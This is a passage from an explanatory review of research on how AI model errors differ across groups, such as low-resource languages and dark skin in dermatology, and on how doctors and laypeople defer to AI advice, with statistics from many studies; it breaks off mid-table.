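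Doubling the data everywhere would halve both groups' errors, but the minority's error would still be 0.167, ten times the majority's. Targeting new data at the minority would be much more effective, because one extra known point per unit of distance lowers the overall average error by 0.017 if it goes to the minority and by 0.003 if it goes to the majority.

Users often know little more than a model's average performance. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models. Their coverage of social impacts, including unequal performance between groups, was sparse and often superficial. Outside evaluators covered such differences more thoroughly.

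### Does error really follow density?

Languages offer the best test because the amount of data varies enormously between them. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech-recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. Its main model got an average of 3.1% of characters wrong in languages with over 50 hours of transcribed training speech, and 18.0% in those with under 10 hours. The error rate was below 10% in 236 of 249 languages in the high-data group, 841 of 881 in the middle group (10 to 50 hours) and only 195 of 546 in the low-data group. The first two proportions are both about 95%, so most of the benefit came from the first few dozen hours of speech.

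Languages with little data may also be harder for other reasons, such as poor recordings. A further experiment in *Omnilingual ASR* tests the effect of data more directly. The researchers left 32 languages out of training, and a standard model then got 26.3% of their characters wrong. A version given ten transcribed clips of the language with each recording got 14.4% wrong. In a related test, clips similar in meaning to the recording cut errors by up to 11% compared with randomly chosen clips, while a deliberately varied set barely helped. This is what one would expect if examples similar to the recording matter most.

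But the size of the effect doesn't match Gans's formula. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in 101 languages. It grouped the languages by how many tokens, or word fragments, each has in a large archive of web pages. The figures below are averages over the largest model in each of six families, before any training to follow instructions.

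| Web text in the language | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million tokens | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 93.9% | 6.1% |
| Over 100 billion | 97.9% | 2.1% |

Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Each of the two middle bands spans a hundredfold increase in text, yet error falls only two- or threefold from one band to the next, whereas Gans's formula predicts a roughly hundredfold fall. This is probably because real cases differ in many ways at once. Doubling the number of points on a line halves the gaps between them, but in ten dimensions it takes about a thousand times as many points to halve the distance between neighbours. The formula is therefore right that error falls as data increase, but it greatly overestimates how fast.

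Translation also tends to be worse for languages with less text on the web. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived from 0 to 1. A language's average score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of web text. German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite having very little web text, perhaps because it is an official EU language with many carefully translated documents. A small amount of well-chosen data may therefore help as much as a lot of ordinary web pages.

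Newer models have narrowed the difference. Between models released in May 2024 and June 2026, the trend for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and for high-resource languages from 0.82 to 0.85. However, the shortfall from a perfect score for low-resource languages went from 3.7 times that for high-resource languages to 3.3 times. This resembles the two-group example, where more data everywhere reduces both errors but does not change their ratio.

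Models with similar average accuracy can have very different gaps between languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on expert-reviewed medical questions in nine languages. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B were each about 65% accurate overall, but Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 percentage points lower in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones, while Gemma's was 9.7 points lower. For five proprietary models, the drop was only 1.9 to 5.5 points. Some of any such gap may come from the test. Replacing machine translations of the questions with expert-reviewed ones shifted scores by an average of 4 to 6 points, up or down, in Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

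### Which examples count as nearby?

In the same medical test, the average loss relative to English was 28.9 points in Zulu and 15.4 in Swahili but only 5.9 in Thai, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese. Zulu, Swahili and Thai had all counted as lower-resource languages. Density depends on how close a group's cases are to any useful training examples, including other groups' examples, and a label such as "low-resource" or "minority" doesn't measure that.

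Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* by holding the amount of fine-tuning data fixed and varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. A model reading chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not they appeared in the fine-tuning data. A model classifying skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data contained none of them. The models had already seen both groups in earlier training, but models trained from scratch showed the same pattern with larger effects.

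The distance between groups in the model's internal representation predicted the difference. This representation is the list of numbers into which the model converts each image before classifying it. An experiment with coloured digits shows why distance matters. A model trained to tell odd numbers from even ones can handle red digits after fine-tuning only on green ones, because colour is irrelevant to the task, but it does badly on numerals missing from the fine-tuning data, because their shapes are different. In two larger radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by camera view or type of procedure raised average group accuracy by about three points.

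So a demographic group can be rare in the data without being isolated in the representation. These results cover only a few datasets and broad groupings such as white and non-white, so they don't show that race and sex never matter. But they suggest checking where a group's cases lie before spending money on balancing the dataset.

### Skin tone or disease?

Dermatology datasets contain mostly light skin, so models would be expected to perform worse on dark skin, but there is little recent direct evidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* compares four apps across the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its reaction to sunlight, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The apps gave the right diagnosis in 25.0% of readings for types I–II, 22.1% for III–IV and 18.4% for V–VI. Each group contained only 34 images, and the lightest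 and darkest groups differed by nine readings out of 136, which could easily be chance. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found 18 eligible studies, only six of which gave complete counts of right and wrong diagnoses.

Skin cancer also dominates the datasets. A clinic that sees more dark-skinned patients may also see more eczema, ringworm and scabies, so a model can fail there because of the diseases, the skin tones or both. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate these causes. They used balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the diagnostic categories so that common ones don't count for more. A model trained on cancer images scored 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on a collection of mostly other diseases, where guessing would score 0.14. On another dataset,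 with the diseases held broadly constant, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

The researchers conclude that disease mix matters more than skin tone. The evidence for this is strong for the cancer model but much weaker for the others. DermLIP, a model trained on a broad range of dermatology images, fell from 0.52 to 0.36 on the disease test, and this drop of 0.16 was only slightly larger than its skin-tone gap of 0.14. For a general-purpose vision model, the skin-tone gap was larger, at 0.18 against 0.16. The comparison is also uneven because the disease test had seven categories, while the skin-tone test had only two, malignant or not. The three skin-tone groups had just 55 to 77 test images each, and with so few images, the gap between the best and worst groups will look sizeable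 even if their true accuracies are equal.

A separate analysis gives stronger evidence that unfamiliar diseases are a problem. For each image, Kunwor and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours in the model's representation and measured the share with the same diagnosis. For the cancer model, this share was 42 percentage points above chance on familiar conditions but only 6 points above on new ones. The model mixed eczema and ringworm together because its training had never required it to tell them apart. This is still a shortage of relevant data, so it fits the density account, but it means adding cancer images of dark skin would leave much of the problem in place.

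### Labels that differ by skin tone

Gans assumes that the answer at every known point is correct. In medicine, these answers are usually labels written by people, and they may be wrong more often for some groups than for others. For example, redness (erythema) is harder to see on dark skin, particularly in a photograph.

In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) studied SkinCon, a dataset of dermatology images labelled for visible signs. Within the same disease, the odds that an image had the label "erythema" were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. If half of the light-skinned images of a disease had the label, about 15% of the dark-skinned ones would. The odds of having the label for darkened patches were 6.2 times as high for dark skin. Two signs that don't depend on colour, raised bumps and scaling, showed no clear difference.

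A model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema, although it never received the patients' skin type. Three automatic methods for finding wrong labels were all worse at finding possible omissions of erythema than a baseline that used only the name of the disease. Two of these methods look for labels that conflict with the model's prediction, but if the model has learned to miss redness on dark skin, its prediction will match a label that misses it too.

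Nobody has yet shown that the labels are wrong. Darkened patches are more common after inflammation in darker skin, so that difference in the labels may be partly genuine. Li and colleagues looked for missing erythema labels by comparing the labels with captions that dermatologists had checked, but only 109 images were usable and the result was inconclusive. The dermatologists had also seen the same photographs, so they may have missed the same redness.

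### What more data would cure

More data is the right remedy when a group's cases lie far from any training example and new examples would fill that gap. A few may be enough. In the study by Kunwor and colleagues, the dermatology model DermLIP reached 0.41 on the unfamiliar conditions with ten labelled examples per disease category, slightly more than with the full training set. The cancer model reached only 0.19 because its representation hardly separated those diseases. It would need broader training or replacement before a few local examples could help.

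Adding data from another source can make a model more or less accurate for a subgroup. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on intensive-care records from one hospital and then added records from others. At one hospital, the additions improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding only patients from one group didn't reliably improve accuracy for that group, and neither the number added nor their statistical similarity to the hospital's own patients predicted the gain.

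The model was less accurate for groups where its predicted rate of the outcome was further from the true rate. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts an outcome for 30% of patients when it happens to 20% must be wrong about at least 10% of them. But the pattern also suggests an easier remedy, which is to adjust the model's probabilities after training to match the observed rates. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining this adjustment with added data.

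Biased labels are different because collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias. Suppose that every known answer for a group in Gans's model is off by the same amount, $\beta$. The straight line between two known answers is then off by $\beta$ as well, and the expected squared error becomes

$$\frac{1}{3\lambda} + \beta^2$$

Extra data shrink only the first term. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the error can never fall below 0.16, so the group fails the user's test of 0.1 at any density. The evaluation may not show this, because the error measured on a test set with the same bias would be close to $1/(3\lambda)$, and the tool would seem to improve as data were added. Removing the bias requires changing the labels. Li and colleagues recommend telling annotators what erythema looks like on dark skin, where it is often violet or dusky instead of red.

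## Do some people follow AI advice more than others?

A model's errors harm a team's decisions only if someone acts on them, and people often respond differently to the same suggestion about the same case. If an employer could tell in advance who tends to follow wrong advice, it could train those people differently or change what they see. Identifying them requires a sound measure of deference and a trait that predicts it. Sound measures exist, but most traits researchers have tried predict very little.

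### Measuring deference

The rates at which people switch to right advice ($r$) and to wrong advice ($w$) come from a design in which people answer before and after they see the AI's advice, which Raees and Papangelis call a judge-advisor design. A single overall rate would not show how well people tell right advice from wrong. If right and wrong advice are equally common when the person and the AI disagree, someone who switches to 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice has the same overall rate, 50%, as someone who switches at random half the time.

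If evaluators didn't record a person's answer before showing the AI's, they often fall back on agreement, meaning how often the final answer matches the AI's. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how much agreement can overstate reliance on AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, about half of them with an AI that listened and suggested diagnoses. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time. The AI also ran in the background of the other consultations, and there the doctors matched its wrong suggestions 40.4% of the time without seeing them. Difficult cases mislead doctors and AI in the same way. Seeing the suggestion added only about 17 percentage points, with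 a confidence interval from −3 to +37.

Measures of underreliance can have a similar problem. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, counts people as underrelying whenever they are wrong and the AI is right. By that measure, participants who received no advice underrelied more than those who received it.

The result also depends on which decision evaluators look at. In the breast-imaging experiment in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified each case and recommended what to do next. Recording only the classifications would have missed much of their deference to the AI. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, trainees who had classified the case correctly still changed their recommendation to match the AI 19.4% of the time. A wrong classification with the right recommendation occurred in only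 4.3% of evaluations.

### How well do laypeople tell right advice from wrong?

The nine-dataset study by Xu and colleagues gives a baseline for people without special expertise. They recruited more than 420 people online to answer 1,886 questions, which ranged from factual searches to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. After excluding one dataset that was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini, they found that the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time.

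The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, each with a short explanation. On 122 of these questions, people adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. They could evidently tell the difference to some extent, but they still usually followed the model when it was wrong.

These agreement rates overstate how often the model changed people's answers. On the questions the model got right, people answered correctly 43.5% of the time without its suggestions and 60.9% of the time with them. If nobody gave up a right answer, the advice corrected about 31% of those who would have been wrong. The others who chose one of the model's suggestions either would have answered correctly anyway or chose its second suggestion, which was wrong.

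On the questions the model got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change that could be chance. Wrong advice could not lower accuracy much because so few people knew these answers to begin with. The larger failure was that people did not catch the model's mistakes. All the participants were laypeople, so the study does not show whether experts would have caught more.

### Does experience protect people?

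The clearest evidence that some people follow AI advice more than others comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

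| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others, though they still misgraded more than half of those mammograms. They may have been more willing to reject bad advice, but these figures cannot rule out that they started with more right answers and abandoned them just as readily.

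A smaller study has a more dramatic result but deserves much less weight. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 clinicians to decide from medical notes whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. For some of the notes, software highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a decision. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training got none of four decisions right (0%), while fully trained clinicians got four of six right (66.7%). Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The researchers' own test gave 3%, but it treated two decisions by the same clinician as unrelated. All ten decisions also concerned the same two children, and one child's notes still contained a sentence stating the diagnosis, which the researchers had meant to remove.

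Experts can also reject AI advice too often. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier findings that professional forecasters valued algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw only the AI's verdict made more errors than online participants on questions the AI got right. The two groups did not clearly differ without AI, so the tutors were probably rejecting good advice. The groups also did not differ significantly when the AI gave written reasons without highlighting, but they did when it gave both, so it is unclear whether explanations make experts less reluctant to accept advice.

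People who follow AI advice less do not necessarily benefit less from it, because the advice they reject may be wrong. The largest study of doctors, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), measured the benefit for 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Across 324 patients, the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the correct probability on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI's effect ranged from making one radiologist's estimates 1.3 points worse to making another's 1.4 points better.

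Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit from AI assistance. When the researchers combined the three, the radiologists with the higher predicted benefit gained 0.07 points and the others gained 0.09. Each estimate is uncertain by more than 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The AI's accuracy mattered more than these three characteristics.

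The study's AI is now old, but its statistical lesson still applies. Measuring skill and benefit on the same cases can make it look as though weaker doctors gain most from AI, even if they don't. A radiologist who has bad luck on those cases looks weak, and will probably do better next time with or without AI. To demonstrate this, Yu and colleagues measured both on the same cases and found that each extra point of unassisted error went with about 0.36 points of extra benefit. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

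The same problem affects a recent claim that AI helps weaker doctors more. In the Spanish simulation, Cusacovich and colleagues found that AI raised accuracy by 34.8 points for the weakest quarter of doctors and lowered it by 3.0 points for the strongest. They ranked the doctors using the same unassisted consultations, about nine per doctor, that served as the baseline for measuring AI's effect. If all 13 doctors were equally good and AI raised everyone's accuracy by 12 points, the average effect, luck would still make the weakest quarter appear to gain about 31 points and the strongest quarter appear to lose about 7, by a rough calculation. Weaker doctors may well gain more, but this result is close to what one would see if they didn't. Cusacovich and colleagues call it hypothesis-generating.

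Experienced doctors sometimes gain a lot from AI advice. In the study of collapsed lungs reported in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. The paper nonetheless argues that junior doctors have the most to gain from right alerts and the most to lose from wrong ones.

### Being watched

People may also reject good advice because they worry about how following it will look. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) paid 220 US residents to identify blurred images. After each answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI they knew was 85% accurate, and they could change their answer to match. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the researcher would also use the call to compare their AI use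 with the average.

The bonus depended only on accuracy, and nobody lost money by using the AI. Even so, participants who expected the review switched to the AI's answer in 39.5% of rounds, compared with 44.0% for the others. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9% for the others.

Almog then checked whether the effect differed by gender, age or ethnicity. This part was exploratory. Only ethnicity showed a significant difference in AI use, which fell by 9.6 points more among non-white participants than among white ones. The estimated rates are:

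| | Without a review | With a review |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 41.5% | 40.7% |
| Non-white participants | 47.7% | 37.3% |

The estimated difference of 9.6 points has a standard error of 4.4, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 points. Only about 84 participants were non-white, and almost two-thirds of the 9.6 points comes from the left-hand column, where they used the AI more than white participants did. If that small group happened to include some unusually keen users, the fall would look larger than it was.

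A larger follow-up replicated the main effect but not the ethnic difference. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers for the same task and told them that a recruitment specialist's scores would help decide who got a better-paid repeat job. When the specialist could see how often workers had switched to the AI's answer, AI use fell from 30.5% to 26.2% of rounds and accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. Almog found no evidence that the effect varied by ethnicity, gender, education or experience, even though about 208 of the workers were non-white. The follow-up wasn't an exact repetition, because these workers had career incentives, while the first experiment isolated the discomfort of being judged. Still, the 9.6-point difference is too uncertain to base a policy on.

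Being watched did not make workers more selective about when they used the AI. When Almog simulated cancelling a random 14% of switches by workers whose AI use was private, their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the watched workers gained. The watched workers were also right to fear being marked down. When returning workers rated one another, they penalised three adopted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they earned more if they picked accurate colleagues.

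The two experiments also show why evaluators should compare groups only on rounds where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Without a review, the first group used the AI in 44.0% of rounds and the freelancers in 30.5%. But the freelancers' first answers were right more often, so they had fewer occasions to switch, and their lower use may reflect less need for the AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

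People who defer equally to AI advice can still get different results, because the advice may repeat what one person already knows and be new to another. This matters if people count the shared evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* works out the consequences for yes-or-no questions.

Suppose a doctor bases a diagnosis on 100 equally informative clues, and an AI uses 30 clues, 27 of which the doctor already has. A doctor who adds the AI's opinion to their own as if it were independent gains three new clues but counts the other 27 twice. If those 27 point the wrong way, double counting can make them outweigh the rest.

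The model turns this into a formula:

$$\text{team accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_H + \beta\tau_A}{\sqrt{2\,(\tau_H + \beta^2\tau_A + 2\beta\lambda\tau_A)}}\right)$$

Here $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ measure how much evidence the person and the AI have, and $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already holds. The person multiplies the AI's evidence by a weight $\beta$. The standard normal distribution function $\Phi$ converts the strength of the evidence relative to its noise into a probability of being right. The term $2\beta\lambda\tau_A$ is the penalty for double-counting, which adds noise but no information.

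The table applies the formula to a doctor who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone, with $\tau_H = 1$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. The last column shows a perfectly rational doctor, who counts every clue once.

| AI's clues | AI alone | Doctor who double-counts | Rational doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.8% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| 30 | 65.1% | 75.1% | 76.4% |
| 80 | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
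| 110 | 77.1% | 76.9% | 77.2% |

The AI with 30 clues is more accurate than the one with 10, but the doctor who double-counts does worse with it. Beyond about 29 clues, the new information starts to outweigh the extra double-counting, and with 80 clues the doctor's accuracy is back to 76.0%. The loss here is less than a percentage point, but double-counting matters much more if people also trust the AI too much. A doctor who gave the 30-clue AI twice the weight would be right only 73.4% of the time.

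Distrust has the opposite effect. A double-counting person can do worse with an AI than alone only if $\lambda > 1 - \beta/2$. The overlap must exceed 50% for someone who gives the AI full weight, and 87.5% for someone who gives it a quarter of that weight. Training someone who distrusts the AI to trust it more could therefore make their decisions worse.

Experts are more exposed to this problem than novices. If the AI's clues are a random sample of all the clues available, an expert who has 90% of all the clues would already have about 90% of the AI's, and a novice who has 20% would already have about 20%. Even if both added in the AI's opinion in exactly the same way, a weak AI could harm the expert but not the novice.

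The paper's own data show little sign of this harm. In ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response, the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. People gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight they should have, and their main mistake was ignoring good advice. They reached 85.1% accuracy with GPT-4o and 79.5% with Llama. The researchers could reject complete correlation neglect but could not tell how much of the overlap people noticed. Overlap should be higher when a radiologist and an AI read the same scan, and Almog cites research by Agarwal and colleagues that found correlation neglect among radiologists.

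### Are personal traits a good enough guide?

Outside medicine, demographic traits predict deference poorly. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found no relationship between reliance on advice and gender, age, education or type of work among about 180 participants. Reliance was slightly higher among people who used generative AI more often, with a correlation of 0.16. A manager who used frequency of use to guess whether an employee defers more than the typical person would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

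Personality may matter too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites evidence that people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking (a low "need for cognition") overrely on AI more. But it argues that anyone can stop checking answers when a task demands more time or attention than they have. Fatigue may therefore lead an expert to defer more than a rested novice would.

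Experience is the most promising predictor of who will resist wrong AI advice, at least on medical images, but even the very experienced mammography readers were wrong more often than right when the AI's advice was wrong. An employer who wants to know who defers too much should therefore test people directly, by recording their answers before and after they see the AI's advice on cases with known outcomes. Anyone with an extreme score should then take a second test on new cases, because some extreme scores will be due to luck.

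## Which groups gain less, or lose, when experts use AI advice?

Testing experts does not show how their use of AI affects the people they make decisions about. A doctor with a good overall record may still reject correct suggestions, or accept wrong ones, mostly for one group of patients. Researchers have looked for such differences in experiments with doctors and in court records.

### Generalists and dark skin

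The skin-diagnosis experiment by Groh and colleagues is the clearest case of a group that gained less. The researchers recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. About a third of the 364 images showed dark skin. The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who passed an attention check and diagnosed at least ten images.

On the eight main diseases, the model that was right 47% of the time overall was about as accurate on images of dark skin (58%) as on images of light skin (56%). Its suggestions raised the share of cases in which doctors named the right disease first from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for generalists. But before they saw any suggestions, doctors were about three percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Among generalists, the suggestions widened that gap by another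 five points.

The advice still helped patients with dark skin, but it helped them less than patients with light skin. If generalists gained nine points on average, and five points less on dark skin than on light, they gained roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark. The experiment cannot show whether doctors and the model together did worse than the better of the two alone, because the model's task was easier than the doctors'.

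For dermatologists, the suggestions barely changed the gap in leading diagnoses. However, a direct comparison of dermatologists and generalists on that measure was inconclusive (*P* = 0.23), so it is less certain that the two groups differ.

Generalists almost certainly accepted fewer of the model's correct suggestions when the skin was dark, which helps explain the wider gap. The model's error rate can't explain it, since it was about the same for both skin tones. Wrong advice can't fully explain it either, because the gap among generalists also widened by five points on a more generous measure that wrong suggestions can't lower. That measure counts a case as right if the correct disease appears anywhere in the doctor's list, which keeps the doctor's own three diagnoses and includes any suggestion the doctor added. The gap could also have widened on this measure if the model had fewer of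 the generalists' mistakes to correct on dark skin, but that is unlikely because they made more mistakes there.

The problem was mainly underreliance on the AI. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know too little about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Lyme disease, for example, typically causes a red or pink bull's-eye rash on light skin, but on darker skin the rash may look brown, black, purple or off-white. A doctor who expects a red rash may dismiss the AI's correct suggestion. Two-thirds of the generalists said they had not had enough training in diagnosing skin disease in non-white patients. When working without the AI, generalists who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. If this explanation is right, warning generalists to distrust the AI on dark skin would widen the gap.

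A dermatologist might catch some of the missed diagnoses later, since generalists said they would refer patients with dark skin for a second opinion 4.4 percentage points more often. The experiment did not follow any patients, so it can't show how much this would help.

Few other researchers have studied the same question. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found 16 studies that compared the diagnostic accuracy of doctors or medical students on light and dark skin. Accuracy was lower on dark skin in 11 of them. Only one of the 16, by Groh and colleagues, tested AI assistance.

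### A study in which the gap narrowed

A newer pair of experiments, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, suggests the opposite. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 623 laypeople and 153 primary-care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

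Each layperson judged 12 photographs, half of them of dark skin, and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended heavily on whether the AI was right. The last column below is calculated from the two columns of changes.

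| What laypeople saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change | AI accuracy needed for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. They did little to help people tell the difference, so the last column hardly changes. The published version of Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports about the same two figures for written explanations, a gain of 13% and a loss of 21%.

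An AI's accuracy can be above the 61% threshold for one group of patients and below it for another. Suppose it is right 83% of the time for the first group and 55% for the second, and people respond to it as they did in the experiment. With predictions alone, their accuracy would rise by 4.7 points for the first group and fall by 1.8 for the second. With written explanations, it would rise by 7.5 points and fall by 2.1. Compared with predictions alone, the explanations would improve average accuracy but slightly reduce it for the second group.

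The physicians had a harder task, typing up to three diagnoses from a photograph. The share of cases in which they named the right disease first rose from 11.5% to about 33%, and wrong advice hardly affected them. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. That may be true, but the physicians also started with very few right answers that wrong advice could change.

To separate expertise from task difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of the students than of the physicians were classified as "deferential". But this label covers anyone who got no case right when the AI was wrong, including students who ignored the AI and made different mistakes. The comparison therefore mixes how often people follow the AI with how much they know. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople were less accurate to begin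 with, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the others.

The share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before answering than when they answered first.

Accuracy gaps between skin tones were smaller with AI advice in both experiments. Each figure below is accuracy on light skin minus accuracy on dark skin, in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval.

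| | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 3.3 (0.9 to 5.7) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.1) |
| Physicians | 4.6 (1.3 to 7.8) | 2.9 (−1.8 to 7.6) |

The researchers take this as evidence that AI reduced the disparities. The intervals overlap so much that the evidence is fairly weak, particularly for the physicians, whose gap with AI could be anything from slightly negative to larger than before.

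Xu and colleagues had also trained their models to be fair across skin tones. Their training method penalises a model if a second network can predict skin tone from the model's internal representation of an image. For the melanoma task, this cut the model's own gap in balanced accuracy between light and dark skin from 9.1 to 2.1 points. But no participant received advice from a model trained without this method, so the experiments can't show how much of the benefit came from the fairness training.

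The advice was also better than the models would normally have given. The physicians' main model had a balanced accuracy of only 47.8% on the four main diseases in the test, but the researchers selected images so that its advice would be right about 79% of the time and fair across skin tones. The experiments therefore show what can happen when advice is accurate and fair, but a hospital may not be able to buy a model that gives such advice.

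### Why did one gap widen and the other narrow?

The accuracy gap between patient groups widened among the generalists whom Groh and colleagues tested, and this needs explaining. If an AI is equally accurate for two groups and doctors make more mistakes in one of them, the AI has more mistakes to correct in that group. The gap should therefore shrink if doctors respond to the AI in the same way for both groups, which is roughly what happened in the newer study.

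Xu and colleagues, including Groh, think the main reason is the AI's accuracy. The weaker model in the earlier experiment was right 47% of the time, compared with about 79% for the model in the newer one. They report that the earlier experiment's artificially improved model, which was right 84% of the time, also reduced the gap among generalists. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the earlier experiment randomly assigned doctors of the same kind to one of its two models and used the same images for both.

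They suggest that a weaker AI leads doctors to adopt more wrong suggestions on difficult cases, such as images of dark skin. That doesn't fit the wider gap in the generous measure, which wrong suggestions cannot lower. More likely, doctors need less knowledge of their own to use an AI they have learned to trust. Groh and colleagues told doctors the correct diagnosis after every image, so they could learn how reliable their model was. On the 236 images where both models gave the same suggestion, generalists changed their list 54% of the time with the weaker model and 61% with the stronger one. A generalist who can't recognise a disease on dark skin may accept a suggestion from an AI that is nearly always right, but has no good way to judge suggestions from an AI that is wrong half the time.

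The studies also covered different diseases and used different screen designs. Groh and colleagues found that moving the "Update my top prediction" button from the top of the list of options to the bottom lowered generalists' assisted accuracy by seven points. That drop was larger than the amount the suggestions had added to the skin-tone gap. Some of the disagreement between the studies may also be due to chance, given the wide intervals in the newer one.

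### A model biased against certain patients

The best-known example of an absolute loss comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each was assigned two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith).

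Half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the heat map could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density, which should have alerted them to the bias.

| | No explanation | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
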